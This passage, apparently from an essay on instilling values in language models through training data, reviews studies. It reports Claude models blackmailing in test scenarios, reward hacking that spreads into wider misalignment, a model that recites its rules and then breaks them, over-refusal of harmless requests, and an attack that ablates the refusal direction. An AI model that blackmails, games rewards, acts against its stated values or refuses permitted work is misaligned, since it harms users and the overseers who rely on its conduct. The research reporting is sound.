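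Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers hardly changed these stances. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the pairs themselves, in which both answers usually took the same side and differed mainly in style. When they wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one of the three training methods raised support for immigration by 0.53. Their results show that later text can change what a model expresses, but they didn't vary the pretraining data, so they can't rule out an effect from earlier text.

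Some behavior is barely visible in the base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks the tendency to give way to a user's opinion through the training of 29 models. It compares the questions on which each base model gave way with those on which the finished model did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.03 and the highest value was 0.31, so these patterns would have been hard to predict from pretraining alone.

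In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrary data it takes to undo the effect of earlier documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter with rules for sharing work among qualified crews and no mention of cost. Another set described AIs that choose the cheapest crew.

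Each model trained on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew. On test voyages where the two rules led to different crews, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite rule. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

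Comparing 190 million tokens with 164 examples overstates the imbalance, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both rules and only the 164 showed the model which rule its trainers wanted. Still, the experiment shows that the documents had only a weak effect once there was any direct evidence against them. Most settings had only one training run, and the invented charter is much simpler than a moral outlook.

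*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), shows the same pattern in two models with identical fine-tuning, which adopted different values depending on which synthetic documents they had been trained on beforehand. Earlier text seems to matter most when later training doesn't settle which values the model should adopt.

Findings were less consistent for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that the benefits of their documents survived it, while OpenAI found that the effects of its stories mostly faded. OpenAI rewarded correct reasoning and code. Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, which its documents also encouraged, so the benefits could persist more easily. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a less favorable test, in which about 200 million tokens of synthetic documents portrayed exploiting flaws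 in a task as compatible with good behavior. A model trained on them still became misaligned more widely when it learned to exploit such flaws.

Even later training on harmless data can weaken a model's values. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them made worse choices in moral dilemmas, though those trained on reflections throughout pretraining still did better than the others. The success rate of one kind of harmful request rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

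### Knowing a value and holding it

Someone who wants to avoid cruelty has to recognize it, and so does someone who wants to be cruel. The same is true of a model, which is why a clear internal representation of cruelty is compatible with either kind of behavior. A simple formula separates the two:

preference for an action = w × c

Here c is how cruel the model represents the action to be, and w is the effect this has on its choice. Suppose c is 0.9 for mocking a grieving man and 0.1 for leaving him alone. The model leaves him alone if w is −1 and mocks him if w is +1. If filtering has blurred the concept so that c is 0.5 for both, the model can't use cruelty to choose between them, whatever w is.

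Word counts might help predict c, but the theory of word embeddings doesn't predict w, because it describes where words lie and not what a system does with them. The formula also simplifies real models, in which w can change with the situation and the character the model is playing.

After the 164 contrary examples in the trading-voyage experiment, the charter model usually ignored the charter when assigning crews, but it could still recite the rules, and its stated preference was to follow them rather than make a profit. In a related test, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

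Baines and colleagues also varied the price of following the charter. As the charter's crew became more expensive, the model kept choosing it with the original examples but chose it less and less often with the contrary ones. Raising the price of acting on a value is a better test of whether a model holds that value than asking the model about it.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude. After training on documents about Claude's values, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. However, models that recalled the documents better tended to blackmail less.

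Clearer representations of harm don't always make a model safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began removing and rewriting harmful text either at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. Starting earlier made safe and harmful examples easier to separate with linear probes. But with ordinary text generation, the models with a later start often resisted harmful requests best. An immediate start helped most when the researchers steered the model towards safer output as it generated text.

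An attacker can also exploit a clear representation. Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from their models' internal vectors. All the models became easy to misuse, and those trained on reflections lost the most resistance. Minder and colleagues suggest that better training may have given these models a sharper representation of harm, which made it easier to find and remove. The models trained on reflections kept their advantage on moral dilemmas, so the values they expressed there depended less on that direction than their refusals did.

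### Tests that a developer can pass too easily

A developer might set a target for a moral association score and adjust the corpus until the model meets it. Suppose eight words for disobedience have an average association with wickedness of 0.10, and the target is 0.05. Moving one rare word from 0.10 to −0.30 would meet the target without changing the other seven. This is a realistic danger, because deleting less than 1% of a newspaper archive nearly eliminated one gender bias score.

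Behavioral targets have the same problem if the training data is too close to the test. After training on scenarios built like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at a rate near zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on the test-like scenarios. Maini and colleagues' finished model resisted harmful requests well, but Minder and colleagues found that it also refused 33.2% of harmless ones. The same base model refused 17.3% with different post-training.

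A fairer test would use situations unlike the added text and measure again after further training on something unrelated. OpenAI's chat and agent tests did this, as did Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, and both gave less encouraging results than tests that resembled the training data.

The strongest argument for choosing pretraining data carefully is that nobody can write an example for every situation a model will meet. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude blackmailed people because its safety training had left a gap, which expectations from pretraining filled. Adding text also does little harm to a model's abilities. Tice and colleagues' models lost an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven standard tests.

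However, the evidence is also weakest on coverage. Baines and colleagues trained a model on examples that illustrated five of the charter's rules, then tested it on two rules that appeared only in the earlier documents. It followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that wasn't trained on documents about the charter. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions. This is a problem for situations that developers can't foresee, because they can't write worked examples of them.

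Post-training might provide the same coverage. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at OpenAI for traits such as honesty in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. Because later examples easily overrode earlier documents, it would be risky to rely on the pretraining corpus without also training the model directly on the intended behavior.

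### Whose values?

These methods work for whatever values the developer chooses. Baines and colleagues' documents instilled the profit rule about as well as they did the charter, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any such technique to give a model their own values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the approach to beliefs about the treatment of animals, on which people disagree deeply.

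At Anthropic, the documents draw on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have. It names five authors, credits "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and received feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. The public can read and criticize it, but the company decides what it contains.

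Even a widely shared value can be interpreted in more than one way, and developers have to choose between the interpretations. Fairness, for example, can mean equality or proportionality. A developer who adds thousands of stories about fairness to the training data has to decide whether the hardest worker in a story gets the largest share. If every story ends with equal shares, the model learns fairness as equality and may never learn that proportionality is also a moral view.

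Filters involve similar judgments, often less visibly. Maini and colleagues trained their filter on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labeled, so labels from one company's model helped determine what counted as harmful in another group's corpus. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies that found cultural biases in content moderation, and note that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A list of banned words flags a slur whether it appears in a threat or in a victim's testimony.

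A model wouldn't be neutral just because nobody chose its training data to shape its values. Bhatia and colleagues found that 67% of the relevant examples they sampled from Alpaca supported the topic, while 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions. An unfiltered web corpus also gives the most weight to the people who write the most.

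Developers can at least let others inspect their choices, as Minder and colleagues did by publishing their constitution, data and models. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they identified it or how much there was. Without those details, nobody outside a company can check whether a filter for cruelty also removed survivors' accounts of it.
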